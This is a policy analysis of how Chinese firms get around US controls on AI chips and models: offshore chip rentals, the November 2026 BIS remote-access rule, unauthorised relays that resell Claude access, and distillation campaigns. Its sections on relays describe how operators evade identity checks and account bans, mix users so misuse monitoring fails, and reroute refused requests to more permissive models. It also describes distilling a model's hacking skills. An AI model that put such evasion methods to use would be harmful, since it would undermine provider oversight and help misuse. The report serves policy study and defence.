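In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to its export regulations. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The chip controls of 2022 and 2023 did not change that position. A Chinese company needed a licence to buy controlled chips for its own subsidiary in Malaysia. But a non-Chinese company could buy the same chips, install them in Malaysia and sell the Chinese company time on them, according to the news site TechSpot.

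In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, Tan (2026) points out that BIS could have limited this by attaching conditions about remote use to its export licences, but historically had not. It had much less power over data centres inside the United States, because selling a chip to a company operating there isn't an export, even if the company's parent is foreign. Tan suggests that the US government may have left both gaps open on purpose, because renting let American agencies see what Chinese developers were doing, kept customers for American technology, and allowed the government to threaten to cut off access later.

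Some past rentals may still end in a legal dispute. In its November rule, BIS made assertions about the status of earlier deployments, and Morrison Foerster calls those assertions "significant but contestable".

### Where Chinese companies rent

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, rented Nvidia chips in the United States from the cloud company Oracle, according to a report in The Information that TweakTown's *Loophole* summarises.

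South-East Asia became more important as a source of computing power. Tan says Alibaba and ByteDance rely mainly on Nvidia chips there to train their most advanced models. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026), a summary of Financial Times reporting, the British company Nscale has about $3 billion of leasing deals with Chinese customers, one of which will give Tencent 6,000 newer GB300 chips in Indonesia.

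The Malaysian state of Johor, across the water from Singapore, attracted many of the data centres. ByteDance is the main tenant of one large operator there. ByteDance also leases space in Norway and plans to expand in Thailand, Brazil and Australia, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *分析称字节跳动占用中国五分之一数据中心容量* (2026).

Customers who rent computing power must share capacity and depend on the operator's timetable, according to Tom's Hardware. Chinese companies were nevertheless negotiating for access to Rubin, the generation of Nvidia chips after Blackwell, in South-East Asia and the Middle East.

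### How much they rent

No company or agency publishes how much computing power Chinese firms rent outside China. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their computing served Chinese firms, and none would answer. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* therefore estimates the amount by adding up reported clusters and scaling up the total to account for unreported ones. The biggest variable in the estimate was a site that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor.

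The median estimate was 1,026,000 H100e, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million. The median is more than a third of the 2.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies can use in total, and more than twice its estimate for smuggled chips.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates an upper and a lower bound for the amount. The upper bound is about 9 million H100e, which is all that was left for anyone to rent from the roughly 20 million sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025, after subtracting chips sold to China, chips owned by companies that don't rent them out, and chips set aside for American AI developers. The lower bound, 670,000, is based on rentals that journalists and companies had reported. King thinks the true figure is probably close to the lower bound. ChinaTalk's estimate is broadly similar, but both draw on much the same reports.

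A companion article by Nick Corvino, *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, estimated the total from what Chinese users and developers do with AI. It also reached 2.8 million H100e, but with a range of 1.9 million to 5.6 million, depending on the share of chips in use at a given moment. Subtracting ChinaTalk's estimates for chips inside China, which add up to about 1.8 million, leaves between almost nothing and 3.8 million H100e of rented computing power, so this second method hardly narrows the range.

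ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use much of this rented computing power for large training runs, because of long-distance data delays. That is hard to reconcile with what Tan reports about Alibaba and ByteDance. A delay between Beijing and Johor should matter little if the whole job runs inside one data centre in Johor. The size of each rental is a more serious limit. INF Tech's 2,300 chips were enough to adapt an advanced model but far too few to train a new one.

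### Chip controls or growing demand?

The timing suggests that the controls contributed to the growth in offshore renting. Chinese companies have steadily trained more of their models abroad since the H20 licence requirement of April 2025, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Techzine. But offshore renting would probably have grown after April 2025 without any new rule, because people everywhere were using more AI. Corvino estimates that the amount of text AI models process grows about fivefold a year.

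Summaries of the Financial Times report also differ on which chips the companies rented. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) names the H20, which would mean they were replacing the chip they had just lost access to. TechSpot mentions the more powerful A100 and H100 families, which the United States had barred from China well before April.

*Chinese cloud providers race to meet surging global AI demand* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, offers a commercial explanation. Alibaba is opening data centres in Turkey, Finland and the Netherlands and expanding in Malaysia, Germany and elsewhere. An analyst Ma interviewed attributes the wider trend to foreign customers' demand for AI, stricter laws about where data must stay, and the need to secure computing and electricity. This explanation makes sense for a service aimed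 at German businesses, but it doesn't explain why a company would train a model in Johor for users in China.

Conditions inside China are better evidence that the controls mattered. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) found that Chinese builders routinely finish a 100-megawatt data centre in under a year and that vacancy rates are high, while export restrictions limit the supply of chips. A company that can easily get a building and electricity at home but trains its models abroad is probably going abroad for the chips. Beijing is partly responsible for the shortage, because it has also restricted imports of foreign chips.

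Overseas leasing, however, does not seem to be growing unusually fast. Everlyn and colleagues expect the big Chinese cloud companies to double their overseas leasing between 2026 and 2029, to nearly 4 gigawatts, or about 26 per cent growth a year. In *Examining China's AI Financing*, Rhodium Group expects capital spending on AI in China to double in 2026 alone. The comparison is rough, because one figure measures electrical capacity and the other money, and the leasing figure leaves out hundreds of thousands of chips that Chinese companies rent from Western clouds.

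If the controls had blocked 3 million H100e of lawful sales, as in the earlier hypothetical, and had caused all of the renting in ChinaTalk's median estimate, the displacement ratio for this channel would be 0.34. If they had caused half of it, the ratio would be 0.17. The evidence supports a ratio above zero but doesn't establish its value.

### What the operator can see

No one who might enforce American rules can see a server once it has been smuggled into Shenzhen, but a rented server has an operator that meters its use and has a contract with a paying customer. The operator also has a strong reason to obey the US government, because it will want to buy more chips.

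In the earlier worked example, displacement into a barely watched channel raised unobserved use from 10 units to 25.6. If operators in that channel had reported 80 per cent of use, the same displacement would instead have lowered unobserved use slightly, to 8.8.

Before November 2026, the American government had not required operators to report this use. King knew of no provider that shared such figures with the government. According to Tan, cloud companies generally say they don't monitor what customers compute, partly for privacy, although they could. American law does allow intelligence agencies to collect information about foreigners abroad from American cloud companies. Tan thinks this is probably why Chinese companies prefer data centres in third countries, where the American government has less reach.

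Customers can also hide their identity, for example by using a shell company to conceal who owns them. Some Chinese companies under American sanctions have used intermediaries to reach American chips, according to TechRadar's *Banned Chinese firms are simply renting US cloud tech*. The operator may also be dishonest, as the suspicions about Megaspeed illustrate. Renting abroad was therefore mostly an open channel that nobody systematically monitored, though an unknown share of it was hidden.

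### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) places two new requirements on exporters. Under the first, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if it knows that the site will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS will review applications case by case.

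A significant volume means more than 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) equates 790,000,000 TPP with roughly 50,000 H100s, or 15,800 TPP per chip, which puts the threshold at about 760 H100s. The known rentals are much larger. ChinaTalk rates a B200 at about 2.5 H100s, which would put INF Tech's rental at more than seven times the threshold and Tencent's Japanese deal at nearly fifty times.

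BIS counts "linked data centers" together, so an operator can't stay below the threshold just by dividing chips among neighbouring buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as sites networked to share resources and work as a unified whole. The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If a data centre bought chips for Malaysian customers and later rents them to Chinese customers above the threshold, the owner or operator needs a licence.

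Data centres already serving Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they face "future export restrictions". Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January.

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show a user, because it considers them less of a threat. Corvino estimates that the recommender systems of China's big apps need computing equal to about 30,000 H100s running continuously. Even if TikTok's foreign operations need another 30,000, honest use of the exemption would cover only a small part of the million or so H100e that Chinese companies may rent. A dishonest customer could claim to be ranking videos while training a model. The exemption has reporting and due-diligence conditions, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access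 Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), so how much computing is rented under it will depend on how closely operators check.

The second requirement is a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is. BIS chose these countries because it considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. BIS also threatened to impose import restrictions and tighter chip licensing on countries that tolerate evasion.

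Demand shifted from direct shipments first to foreign subsidiaries and then to rented computing, and with this rule, enforcement has followed it each time. This sequence will probably continue because the new rule covers data centres overseas but not in the United States. Tan had warned in May that restricting only foreign rentals would encourage Chinese companies to rent there. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill the House of Representatives had passed by then, would cover rentals in both places by treating remote access as an export.

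If Chinese demand does move to American data centres, the controls will have failed to deny Chinese users computing power, but the demand will be where American agencies can see it best.

### How governments and companies responded

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, promptly told data-centre operators to comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He also asked Washington to clarify how the licences would work and what services the centres could still sell to third parties, The Star reported in *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). When the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies on 24 November, Malaysia told operators to stop serving them.

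Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim set a limit on this cooperation. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) quotes him telling parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies, but not conditions that stopped Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own market. He was talking mainly about chip manufacturing, so his answer doesn't settle how Malaysia will treat chip rentals.

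Singapore's ministries said they were studying the measure and looking for ways to secure "trusted access" for local businesses, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). Beijing called the controls "economic coercion". On 20 November, President Trump went further than his officials' rule, saying, "We're not allowing data centers to go into other countries". He promised penalties but gave no details.

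Investors in Malaysia reacted quickly. Shares in MN Holdings fell by as much as 19 per cent on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). Data centres and cloud computing had made up 35 per cent of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. A property consultant in Johor, quoted in Mustaffa's *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026), said that investors had become more selective but had not left. But a former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity under contract in South-East Asia "may not happen". He said that operators had sometimes reserved large amounts of electricity in advance, half of it for Chinese clients.

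### Do buyers in the five countries go short?

When officials took grain from Mantes for Paris, people in Mantes had less to eat. A university in Kuala Lumpur that wants to buy advanced chips must now apply for a licence because of what other buyers in Malaysia might do with theirs, while an American cloud company building in the same city doesn't have to. If the university's order waits and the chips go to an American buyer instead, the rule has moved a shortage from one buyer to another.

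The university can still rent computing from the American company, though, and may find this easier than before. In an invented example, a planned data centre in Johor will have 10,000 chips, and a Chinese client has reserved 5,000 of them. If the client drops out and the owner builds anyway, other customers have twice as many chips to rent, and rents should fall. If the bank withdraws its loan because the client has left, the data centre never opens and local customers lose the 5,000 chips they could have used.

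Both outcomes will probably occur somewhere. Existing data centres already have their chips, so losing Chinese tenants in February should make computing cheaper for other customers at first, unless the operators can sell the chips abroad. The harm to local buyers would come later, through cancelled projects and slow licences. *Clearer US chip rules sought* (The Star, 2026) reports that Malaysian companies were already asking for clearer guidance and support, but this isn't evidence of a shortage. Evidence would be longer waits or higher prices for Malaysian buyers than for similar buyers in, say, Australia.

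The five governments may mind the lost investment more than any shortage of chips. That loss is real, but it is different from a shortage moved from elsewhere, because much of the planned computing power was for customers in China.

### What to look for in 2027

The most useful data will be in the licence applications that existing data centres have to file to keep their Chinese customers. BIS did not estimate how much computing the rule would affect, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). If the agency published the total TPP in the applications by country, along with its decisions, researchers would have their first count of this channel to compare with ChinaTalk's estimate.

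They would also need to know what would have happened without the rule. The forecast by Everlyn and colleagues is a reasonable starting point because it predates the rule by two months. It implies that Chinese cloud companies would lease about 2.5 gigawatts abroad by the end of 2027, up from about 2 in 2026. A shortfall from that forecast would give a rough idea of how much leasing the rule blocked. It could understate the effect, since many of the contracts last five to seven years and a tenant might keep the building but fill it with chips that the rule doesn't cover.

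The rule on remote access also applies in Australia, Norway and the Gulf, so large new Chinese rentals of American chips there would mean either that BIS had approved them or that someone had hidden the customer. Comparing leases with licences would help show which.

Movement to smaller sites should be easier to recognise. Importers in the Philippines split their shipments to stay below the value at which inspections began, and data centres could do something similar, which would produce a cluster of contracts just under 12,000,000 TPP. Holding ChinaTalk's million H100e would take about 1,350 unlinked sites of that size. Such an arrangement would suit training a large model poorly but might work for answering users' questions.

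Researchers can use trade statistics to measure smuggling repeatedly. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If that gap widened after February 2027, or a similar one opened for another country, it would suggest that companies that used to rent chips were now buying smuggled ones. Black-market prices should also rise if former renters start bidding for hardware, although a change in H200 approvals or in China's own import limits could raise them too.

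## Resold access to blocked AI models

Chinese developers who want to use an American model need only an account, not a smuggled or rented chip, because the model runs on its owner's servers. Anthropic doesn't sell accounts in China, so many of these developers use a relay service, an unauthorised intermediary that holds accounts elsewhere and resells access. Chinese developers call these services "transfer stations", and some researchers call them "shadow APIs".

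Smuggled chips cost more than lawful ones, but resold access to Anthropic's Claude models usually costs far less than the official price. The ban alone can't explain a discount, so it is harder to tell how much of this trade the ban pushed out of official channels.

### How Anthropic tightened access

*How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) gives a good account of this market. The study, written for ChinaTalk, is based on informal conversations and desk research. Even before the recent restrictions, signing up for Claude required a phone number, an overseas credit card and a matching billing address, which many people in mainland China don't have.

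Anthropic's ownership ban of September 2025 cut off Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. An Anthropic executive said the ban would cost the company "the low hundreds of millions of dollars" in revenue, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). This forecast, made on the day of the announcement or shortly before it, is a rough measure of how much open use the ban blocked.

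In April 2026 Anthropic added identity checks, which Qian describes as the strictest on any major consumer AI platform at the time. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published that September, signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country can trigger a check, and the company bans accounts that fail. Qian writes in her acknowledgements that she still reached Claude from mainland China without triggering a check.

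Relays also break Chinese rules, which require AI services to register and pass a security assessment. According to Qian, the authorities mostly leave small operators alone, though the risk grows with the size of the business. Relay operators therefore have more reason to hide from Anthropic than from the Chinese authorities.

### Who runs the relays and who uses them

Qian divides the trade into three layers. At the top, suppliers collect Claude accounts in bulk, along with the identities and payment methods attached to them. In the middle, the relay operator runs a server outside China that passes customers' requests to Claude through those accounts and returns the answers. At the bottom, customers pay in yuan through WeChat or Alipay and keep using their normal coding software.

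The customers include professors, students, hobbyists and programmers at technology companies. Some businesses run internal work through a relay or build one into their own products, and small resellers buy access wholesale and sell it on the shopping site Taobao. Fraudsters also buy access. Anthropic found a Chinese app studio that used resold access to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps. The personas talked to at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April 2026.

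Few participants run more than one or two links in the chain. When Anthropic bans a relay's accounts, the suppliers above it and the customers below it remain, and a replacement can be running within hours, whereas smuggling a server takes much longer. Some firms specialise in replacing banned accounts within a day, according to 안 (2026), in *[안광섭 AI 진테제] 중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매*, a column for ZDNet Korea.

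Faster bans should still push relay prices up, even if operators replace banned accounts quickly. Suppose an account costs a relay operator $20. If it brings in $60 of sales before Anthropic bans it, he makes $40, but if it brings in only $15, he loses $5. Qian mentions public lists that rank relays by live price and reliability. A record of those prices before and after April 2026 would help show whether the identity checks worked.

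Nobody knows how many relays there are. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes an office building in Beijing's university district where, according to one occupant, six of roughly 30 tenants sell access to Claude. The district is full of programmers, so the building is weak evidence about the rest of the country. 안 cites The Information for a national estimate of thousands to tens of thousands of resellers. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026), a third-hand summary, reports only the higher end of that range.

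Anthropic and the White House have mostly described relays as a way for Chinese AI laboratories to copy American models. Qian thinks this misreads the market, because the laboratories are only a few of the customers in a much larger retail trade. Anthropic's later findings partly support her. Some accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which suggests that these networks sell to anyone who pays. But Anthropic also concluded that MiniMax, one of the laboratories, had set up its own relay through a shell company.

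### Why relays undercut the official price

AI companies charge API customers by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word. Relays typically charge 1 yuan for tokens that cost $1 from Anthropic. At about seven yuan to the dollar, this is a discount of roughly 86 per cent, within the 70 to 90 per cent range Qian reports.

A chip smuggler must pay close to full price for each chip, while a relay operator can get tokens for much less than Anthropic's list price. New API accounts have come with $5 of free credit, which suppliers collect in bulk. Others resell other people's unused allowances or use discounts meant for companies and universities.

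Shared subscriptions are another source of resold access. Anthropic sells a $200 monthly plan that allows far more use than $200 would buy by the token, which it can offer partly because few subscribers use their full allowance. In a hypothetical case, a fully used plan yields tokens that would cost $2,000 through the API. An operator who divides the plan among many customers and charges them 15 per cent of the API price collects $300, for a profit of $100. This breaks Anthropic's rules but doesn't require theft.

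Other accounts cost the operator nothing because somebody paid for them with a stolen card. Anthropic says relays also often use access keys stolen from legitimate companies, leaving those companies with the bill. Qian could not establish how much of the supply comes from fraud. Anthropic can see the accounts but has investigated the worst networks most closely, so its description may not fit a small relay that shares a few subscriptions.

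An operator can also save money by delivering less than he sold. A customer who orders Opus, one of Anthropic's most capable models, may get answers from a cheaper Claude model or a Chinese one. Some relays use more tokens than necessary, which raises the total bill despite the low price per token. The higher bill isn't always deliberate. Resending earlier text normally costs almost nothing within one account, but the customer loses that saving each time the relay switches accounts.

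The last source of income is the customer's data. A relay can store every question and answer that passes through it, and records of programmers working with Claude are valuable for training other models. Several Chinese developers have said publicly that resale only attracts customers and that the profit comes from the records. Qian could not verify this in May 2026. In September, Anthropic reported that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, had bought records of exchanges with Claude from data vendors, who got them from intermediaries. This confirms that such records are sold, but it does not show how much of the discount the sales fund.

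### What customers get for their money

*Real Money, Fake Models*, an audit by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) at CISPA, a German information security research centre, checked what some of these services deliver. The researchers started with papers from two 2024 AI conferences whose code was public. Of 92 projects that used a commercial model, 21 reached it through at least one relay. The researchers then searched other public code for the same relays and found 17 services in total, which 187 papers had used. Conferences and journals had accepted 116 of those papers.

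Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services. Four had closed by the time the researchers finished writing, so a scientist trying to repeat an experiment might find the service gone.

The researchers then tested eight models on each of three popular services. They sent each of the 24 combinations a set of questions and checked the model's identity by comparing the answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24, or 45.83 per cent, failed this check. The method seems reliable, since it was right 96 per cent of the time on test services where the researchers had chosen the models themselves.

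Two services sold OpenAI's GPT-5 but gave answers that looked like those of GLM-4, a small Chinese model. In four of the 11 failures, though, the answers matched a larger or newer model from the same family, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of Gemini 2.0 Flash, so those customers didn't necessarily get a worse model than the one they ordered.

The biggest fall in quality was in a model that passed the identity test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. It answered 83.82 per cent of questions from an American medical licensing exam correctly through the official API, but about 37 per cent through the three relays. Its accuracy on a legal test also fell by more than 40 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the relays may have been using the real model with its reasoning reduced or switched off to save money. The three relays had nearly identical results, so they may have shared a supplier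 or a setting.

The researchers found no relationship between a relay's price and how much accuracy its customers lost, but with only 24 combinations they could easily have missed a moderate one.

The audit didn't test any Claude models, so it doesn't measure the quality of resold Claude. The tests ran from September to December 2025, before Anthropic's identity checks, and covered only three services that were popular with researchers. They show that relays often sell something other than the official product, but a ratio from these three services shouldn't be applied to the whole market.

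### How much of this trade did the ban cause?

Some relays would exist even if Anthropic sold access to its models in China. A student who can't afford the official price would still want a discount of 86 per cent, and people who share subscriptions or steal access keys would still have access to sell. The services in the CISPA audit also resold models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models are not blocked in China. Customers may have found it convenient to buy every model from one place.

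Other customers want access more than a low price. One of the audited services charged the official rate for GPT-5, and another charged 9 per cent above the official rate for a smaller OpenAI model. OpenAI doesn't serve China either, and a customer with an overseas card and permission to use the official service would have little reason to pay an anonymous reseller the same price or more.

The relay market is also older than Anthropic's recent restrictions, since researchers who presented papers in 2024 were already using it. Its existence therefore doesn't show that the ownership ban or the identity checks had any effect. According to IANS, some resellers have responded to tighter controls by setting up companies abroad to sign business contracts with Anthropic or Amazon's cloud service. This is evidence that their methods changed, but resold use could have risen or fallen.

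The discount also makes a displacement ratio harder to calculate. Suppose a developer would buy $100 of tokens a month from Anthropic if she could. Because of the ban, she instead spends $30 a month at a relay that charges 15 per cent of the official price, and gets tokens that would officially cost $200. Her displacement ratio is 0.3 in money but 2 in tokens. If she would have chosen the cheap relay anyway, the ban blocked none of her use, so none was displaced.

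Relay revenue can therefore be small even if displacement is large. If the ownership ban blocked $200 million of use, relays charging 14 per cent of the official price could replace all of it with $28 million in sales. Ten thousand relays would each need only $2,800 in sales on average. Relays probably didn't replace all of it, because the ban affected companies, and a large company is more likely than a student to need proper invoices and to worry about an anonymous operator reading its code. Its employees might still use a relay without telling anyone.

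Substituted models lower the estimate of how much access has moved into the hidden channel. If a relay sells 100 units of Claude but supplies a Chinese model for 30 of them, only 70 units of Claude have moved there. For the other 30, customers have in effect bought a lawful replacement sold as Claude.

### The distillation campaigns

The largest known users of relays are AI laboratories that want Claude's answers as training data. Training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model is called distillation. Companies often distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. Distilling a competitor's model can reproduce some of its abilities at a fraction of the original cost.

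In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of about 700 exchanges per account, which would not be unusual for a busy programmer. Anthropic attributed about four-fifths of the exchanges to MiniMax and about 1 per cent to DeepSeek. The September report added four companies.

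| Laboratory | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none reported | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count |
| Zhipu | none reported | over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
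| Xiaomi | none reported | over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| SenseTime | none reported | no count |

The totals cover different periods, so they are a poor way to rank the laboratories. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day over two weeks, roughly half of Alibaba's daily average over three months. The September figures may be higher because the laboratories were doing more, because Anthropic had become better at detecting their activity, or both.

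Anthropic says that some of the later exchanges were requests that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed to Claude from their own customers. People using Moonshot's Kimi model received answers that Claude had written, and Moonshot saved at least some of those answers for training. These exchanges served customers as well as training, so the counts don't measure how much training data the companies collected.

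In June, between the two reports, Anthropic sent American lawmakers a letter accusing Alibaba of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities. It described the campaign as the largest known attack of its kind on the company, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). Lawfare reports that the campaign involved 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The September report covers most of the same period, so the two totals can't be added. Google and OpenAI had made similar complaints about Chinese companies in February.

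Anthropic says the February campaigns broke its terms of service as well as its regional rules, so a laboratory would probably have needed to conceal a campaign even if Claude were on sale in China. The ban does remove the open accounts that the laboratory's staff might otherwise have used for ordinary work. Alibaba, for instance, also used Claude to help develop its internal systems for building models.

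### How the accused companies and China responded

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not answered the February accusations when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Alibaba had not replied to the state-run Global Times when the newspaper covered the June letter in Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, who called distillation a common industry technique and attributed the complaint to American anxiety about losing technological dominance. Distillation is common, as Anthropic agrees, but that doesn't answer the charge that Alibaba used thousands of fake accounts.

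Many people outside China were unsympathetic too. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, reported that commentators pointed to Anthropic's own use of other people's work. In 2025 the company paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. This makes Anthropic a less sympathetic victim, but it has no bearing on whether the campaigns took place.

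Outsiders can't check the attributions, which is a better reason for caution. Anthropic has published counts and descriptions of the evidence but not the account records behind them. It competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for tighter export controls, which the accusations help to justify. However, some of the February evidence came from industry partners who had seen the same people on their own systems, and American security agencies named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory on 8 September.

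China's commerce ministry rejected the American government's charges as having no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). But two weeks later, according to 안, The Information reported that China's internet regulator had questioned all seven companies in Anthropic's report and then focused on DeepSeek and Moonshot. 안, who discloses that he helps MiniMax sell its products in South Korea, thinks the regulator was worried about Chinese users' data going to an American company. If he is right, the regulator acted because it took at least part of Anthropic's account seriously.

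### What Anthropic can see through a relay

A chipmaker can't see how a smuggled chip is used, but a request to Claude sent through a relay still has to reach Anthropic's servers to get an answer. Anthropic's systems can read the text, refuse to answer and ban the account. They can't directly identify who wrote the request, because the network address and account belong to the relay.

The dating-app studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-playing service, and nothing within a single conversation showed that the other person thought they were talking to a human. The studio would have had a harder time hiding the deception if it had been required to identify itself and explain its product.

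Relays also mix unrelated people's activity in the same account. Anthropic investigated one account and found that it served more than a dozen customers, who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One of them spent about an hour on a grant application for research into the family of viruses that includes smallpox. Anthropic usually looks for misuse by comparing many conversations and accounts, but Qian argues that this works less well when a relay spreads one person's activity across its accounts and mixes it with other people's.

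Very large campaigns are easier to find because they have to send many similar requests. In February, DeepSeek's accounts sent similar requests at coordinated times and shared payment methods. Anthropic traced some of the accounts to particular researchers, and matched details of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of Moonshot's senior staff. It caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

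These successes show that relays don't hide all use from Anthropic, but not what share of relay use it identifies, because it can't count the campaigns it missed. If Anthropic can identify the customer behind 90 per cent of direct use and 10 per cent of relayed use, as in the earlier worked example, the amount of use by people it can't identify rises when displacement exceeds about 0.11. But if it can read relayed and direct requests equally well, the amount of text it can't read rises only when displacement exceeds 1.

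That second condition often fails. Some customers reach Claude through services whose contracts prevent Anthropic from keeping a record of requests. Requests that a relay sends to another model never reach Anthropic. Once a laboratory trains its own model on Claude's answers, Anthropic can't monitor what people do with that model, which may lack Claude's safeguards.

In a case from May 2026, Anthropic's safety system blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on making a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists in unsupported regions covert access to Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relays, but the operator was back within days. The platform's developers had also begun using more permissive models from other companies for questions that Claude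 would refuse.

Secretly forwarding requests has also let an American company see more. Because Moonshot and DeepSeek passed on their customers' requests, Anthropic saw material that the customers thought they were giving to a Chinese company. It included footage from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu and work on a police system for comparing people's movements with official records. Without the forwarding, an American company probably wouldn't have seen any of it.

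Anthropic has tried to make its defences depend less on knowing who the customer is. Claude now provides a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which makes its answers less useful for training a competing model even if the account goes undetected. Honest customers also lose access to the full reasoning. Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's strongest widely available model, but gave up because of the safeguards. It says Zhipu's staff then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because they thought those had weaker protection.

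Limiting a model to a small group of approved users seems to have worked better. As of September, Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or its predecessor, Mythos Preview, neither of which was open to the public. A relay needs a steady supply of disposable accounts, which a short list of vetted organisations doesn't provide. Such a list also excludes many people who would have used the model lawfully, and some of them will look for the closest substitute.

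## Chinese chips and downloadable models as lawful replacements

A Shanghai company that can't get Nvidia chips may buy Huawei's instead, and a programmer who loses access to Claude may download a Chinese model and run it at home. Unlike a smuggler or a relay operator, neither breaks a rule. But lawful replacements can still reduce what the agency or company imposing the control sees. BIS gets no licence application when Huawei sells a chip in Shanghai, and Anthropic doesn't receive the prompts the programmer enters into the new model.

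### What Chinese chipmakers can supply

Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, 44 per cent fewer than a year earlier, according to figures from the market research firm IDC in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, had 7 per cent of the market, and Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Hygon together had 12 per cent. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, put Chinese makers' combined share above half.

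Those shares measure the number of chips, and Huawei's chips are much weaker than Nvidia's best. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million in 2026, with the computing power, on paper, of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. That is more computing power than Epoch thinks smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025, but less than 4 per cent of what Nvidia will ship worldwide in 2026. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, does arithmetic about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

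Slow arithmetic matters less when a model is writing an answer than when it is processing the prompt. Processing the prompt takes a lot of arithmetic. The model then writes the answer one token at a time and has to read its weights from memory again for each token, so memory speed matters more. Epoch AI assumes that the better version of the Ascend 950 costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar but no more memory speed per dollar.

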